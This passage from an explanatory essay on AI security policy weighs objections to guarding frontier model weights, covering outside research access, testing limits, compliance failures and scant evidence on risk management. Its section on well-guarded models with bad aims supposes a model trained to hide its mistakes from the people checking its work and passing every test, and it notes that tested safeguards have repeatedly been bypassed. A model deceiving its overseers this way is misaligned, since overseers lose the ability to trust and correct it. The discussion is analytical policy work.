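The objection is therefore a strong argument against spending heavily to protect an old model, particularly from ordinary criminals, but a weak one when the model is a developer's newest and still unreleased. It is supported by observation in the case of hacking and by conjecture for most other dangers.

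### Secrecy and outside research

Strong security can make a model harder to study. Some safety research requires access to the weights, and AISI's work on how models function relies partly on open-weight models. Few outsiders could afford to train their own frontier model, so if developers give them no access, only the developers' employees can look for certain faults.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release, but has no legal power to demand access and depends on developers' goodwill. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one.

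A company may withhold a model for reasons unrelated to security. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing leads to secrecy, which makes public debate and cooperation on safety research harder. If this is right, a developer that puts capability first could easily become more secretive without becoming more secure.

Developers can keep a model's weights private and still give researchers the same kind of supervised access that auditors get. The researchers can then publish what they find. This arrangement costs money and excludes some people.

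Outside researchers are known to need access. It is a conjecture that stronger security would harm safety more by limiting safety research than it would help by adding protection. The balance probably depends on whether the developer also provides controlled access.

### Capable AI as a defence

Another objection is that capability improves security. Models can search a company's software for flaws and help repair them before an attacker finds them. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent identified 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. A developer that slowed its research to strengthen its own defences might delay tools that would help everyone improve theirs.

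Attackers can use the same tools, and the 2026 report finds it uncertain whether they or defenders will benefit more. Attackers need only one exploitable flaw, but defenders have to patch it on every affected machine, which can take months in a hospital or a factory even if a model writes the patch in a minute.

Defenders therefore benefit most when they get a new model first. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. A developer can give banks and software companies early access, but they lose that head start if someone steals the weights in the first week. So although the objection is a fairly good argument for developing capable models, it is a poor justification for careless security.

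AI has been observed to help defenders find flaws. Whether faster progress makes society safer overall is still conjecture.

### Compliance in place of protection

Rules can also make companies better at documenting security than at providing it. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) distinguishes safety, which depends on how much risk society will tolerate, from security, which depends on a policy its owner writes. By these definitions, a company can fully follow its safety framework while its AI remains unsafe for the people around it.

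Adding safeguards can also create new weaknesses. Singhal draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and depend closely on one another. A safeguard added after one accident can lead to another. For example, a company might install software that reads every researcher's files to look for theft, but an intruder who takes over that software can then read them all.

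There is good evidence from other industries that companies can satisfy security rules on paper without being secure. US defence contractors declared themselves compliant while lacking basic safeguards, and South Korean companies kept their security certificates after data breaches. These cases show that weak checks fail to catch poor security, but not that the rules made security worse than it would have been without them. It is plausible that rules do make security worse if staff spend their time on forms instead of repairs, but this remains a conjecture.

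### How testing routines make safety claims acceptable

Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue in *Security practices in AI development* that security practices made developers' safety claims acceptable to the public and regulators without guaranteeing that the models were safe. By security practices they mean training models to behave well and testing them, rather than guarding weights.

The argument starts with how developers train models to follow human preferences. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and its predictions guide further training. But people rank answers inconsistently, and the second model may learn the wrong preferences from their rankings. No set of rankings can cover everything a general-purpose model can do.

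Developers then use red teaming, in which people or other models try to provoke harmful behaviour. This finds some of the remaining faults, and the developers retrain the model to remove them. Spelda and Stritecky compare the problem to testing ordinary software. A program with 50 yes-or-no branches can have more than a quadrillion possible paths, so nobody can run them all. Testers can only predict how the program will behave from the paths they have tried, and the same is true of a language model.

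Companies still want customers and officials to accept that their models are safe. According to Spelda and Stritecky, companies seek this acceptance through routines and announcements in which they acknowledge the limits of current methods, promise research to overcome them, and present their testing as evidence of responsibility. The paper cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, as an example of the effect of these practices, because it relied on red teaming to identify harmful capabilities.

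The technical half of this argument is sound. Researchers have repeatedly got past safeguards that developers had tested, and a finite set of tests can't prove that a general-purpose model will always behave safely. However, hardly any complicated product comes with such a guarantee. Aircraft makers can't test every combination of weather, pilot error and worn parts, but they can estimate how often failures will happen. AI developers mostly can't do that yet, which seems a more serious problem than the lack of a guarantee.

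The social half of the argument has less evidence. An executive order that mentions red teaming shows that officials took it seriously, but not that they thought it sufficient or would have written stricter rules without it. This half is an interpretation of documents, so its grade is conjectured.

Spelda and Stritecky recommend that developers involve a wider range of people in testing and use small models more often for specific tasks. A model that only matches candidates to vacancies is much easier to test than one that also writes code and answers medical questions. Small models are sensible for many businesses, but they don't help with frontier models, which developers are trying to make good at everything.

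Their criticism also applies, less strongly, to the protection of weights. Hiring a team to try to steal a dummy file is a clearer test than checking whether a model will always behave, but a company may still present one failed attempt as proof that its weights are secure.

### Well-guarded models with bad aims

Even perfect protection of the weights would not change a model's aims. Suppose a developer accidentally trains a model to hide its mistakes from the people who check its work. Even if no spy can copy the model and no outsider can alter it, the developer's own staff could give it access to company code and release it to customers because it did well in every test. The hidden flaw would then reach users without any security breach.

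This objection is decisive against the claim that security is enough, but weaker against the claim that security helps. As Singhal puts it, a security mechanism "contributes to safety without establishing it". Isolation can limit what a badly behaved model reaches during testing, and logs can help staff notice what it did.

Security can also compete with work on a model's aims for money and staff. A developer with 50 spare engineers has to decide how many should guard the weights and how many should study what the model has learned. Studying the model may be more urgent if the developer is far ahead and its latest model behaves strangely. But if a foreign state is close to copying the weights, the findings from that study will protect people only from the developer's own copy.

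### Limited evidence on whether risk management works

Better data would help settle several of these disputes, but very little exists. In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues reviewed methods ranging from red teaming to safety frameworks and found only limited evidence of how well AI risk management works in practice. One reason is that companies and governments collect few incident reports.

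There is also little outside evidence on whether companies follow their own frameworks. Most are recent, and there is no standard audit. The report cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies had kept some much better than others. When a developer decides that a model's risks are acceptable, there is no established way to check that decision before release.

The report covers research published before December 2025, so it predates the main 2026 incidents and most of the new legal powers. Those incidents revealed much more about failures in testing than about which safeguards succeed, since a company that stops an intruder has little reason to announce it.

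Nobody has measured how access controls or break-in tests affect the safety of frontier AI, so there is no basis for concluding that they don't work, or that a developer with a long list of them is safe. This leaves governments with what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for proof, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

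The dilemma is easier to resolve for some measures than for others. A government can require developers to report stolen weights and escaped models at little cost, and the reports would be useful even if the first security rules turned out to be badly designed. Forcing a developer to rebuild its data centres is much harder to reverse, so it needs stronger evidence.
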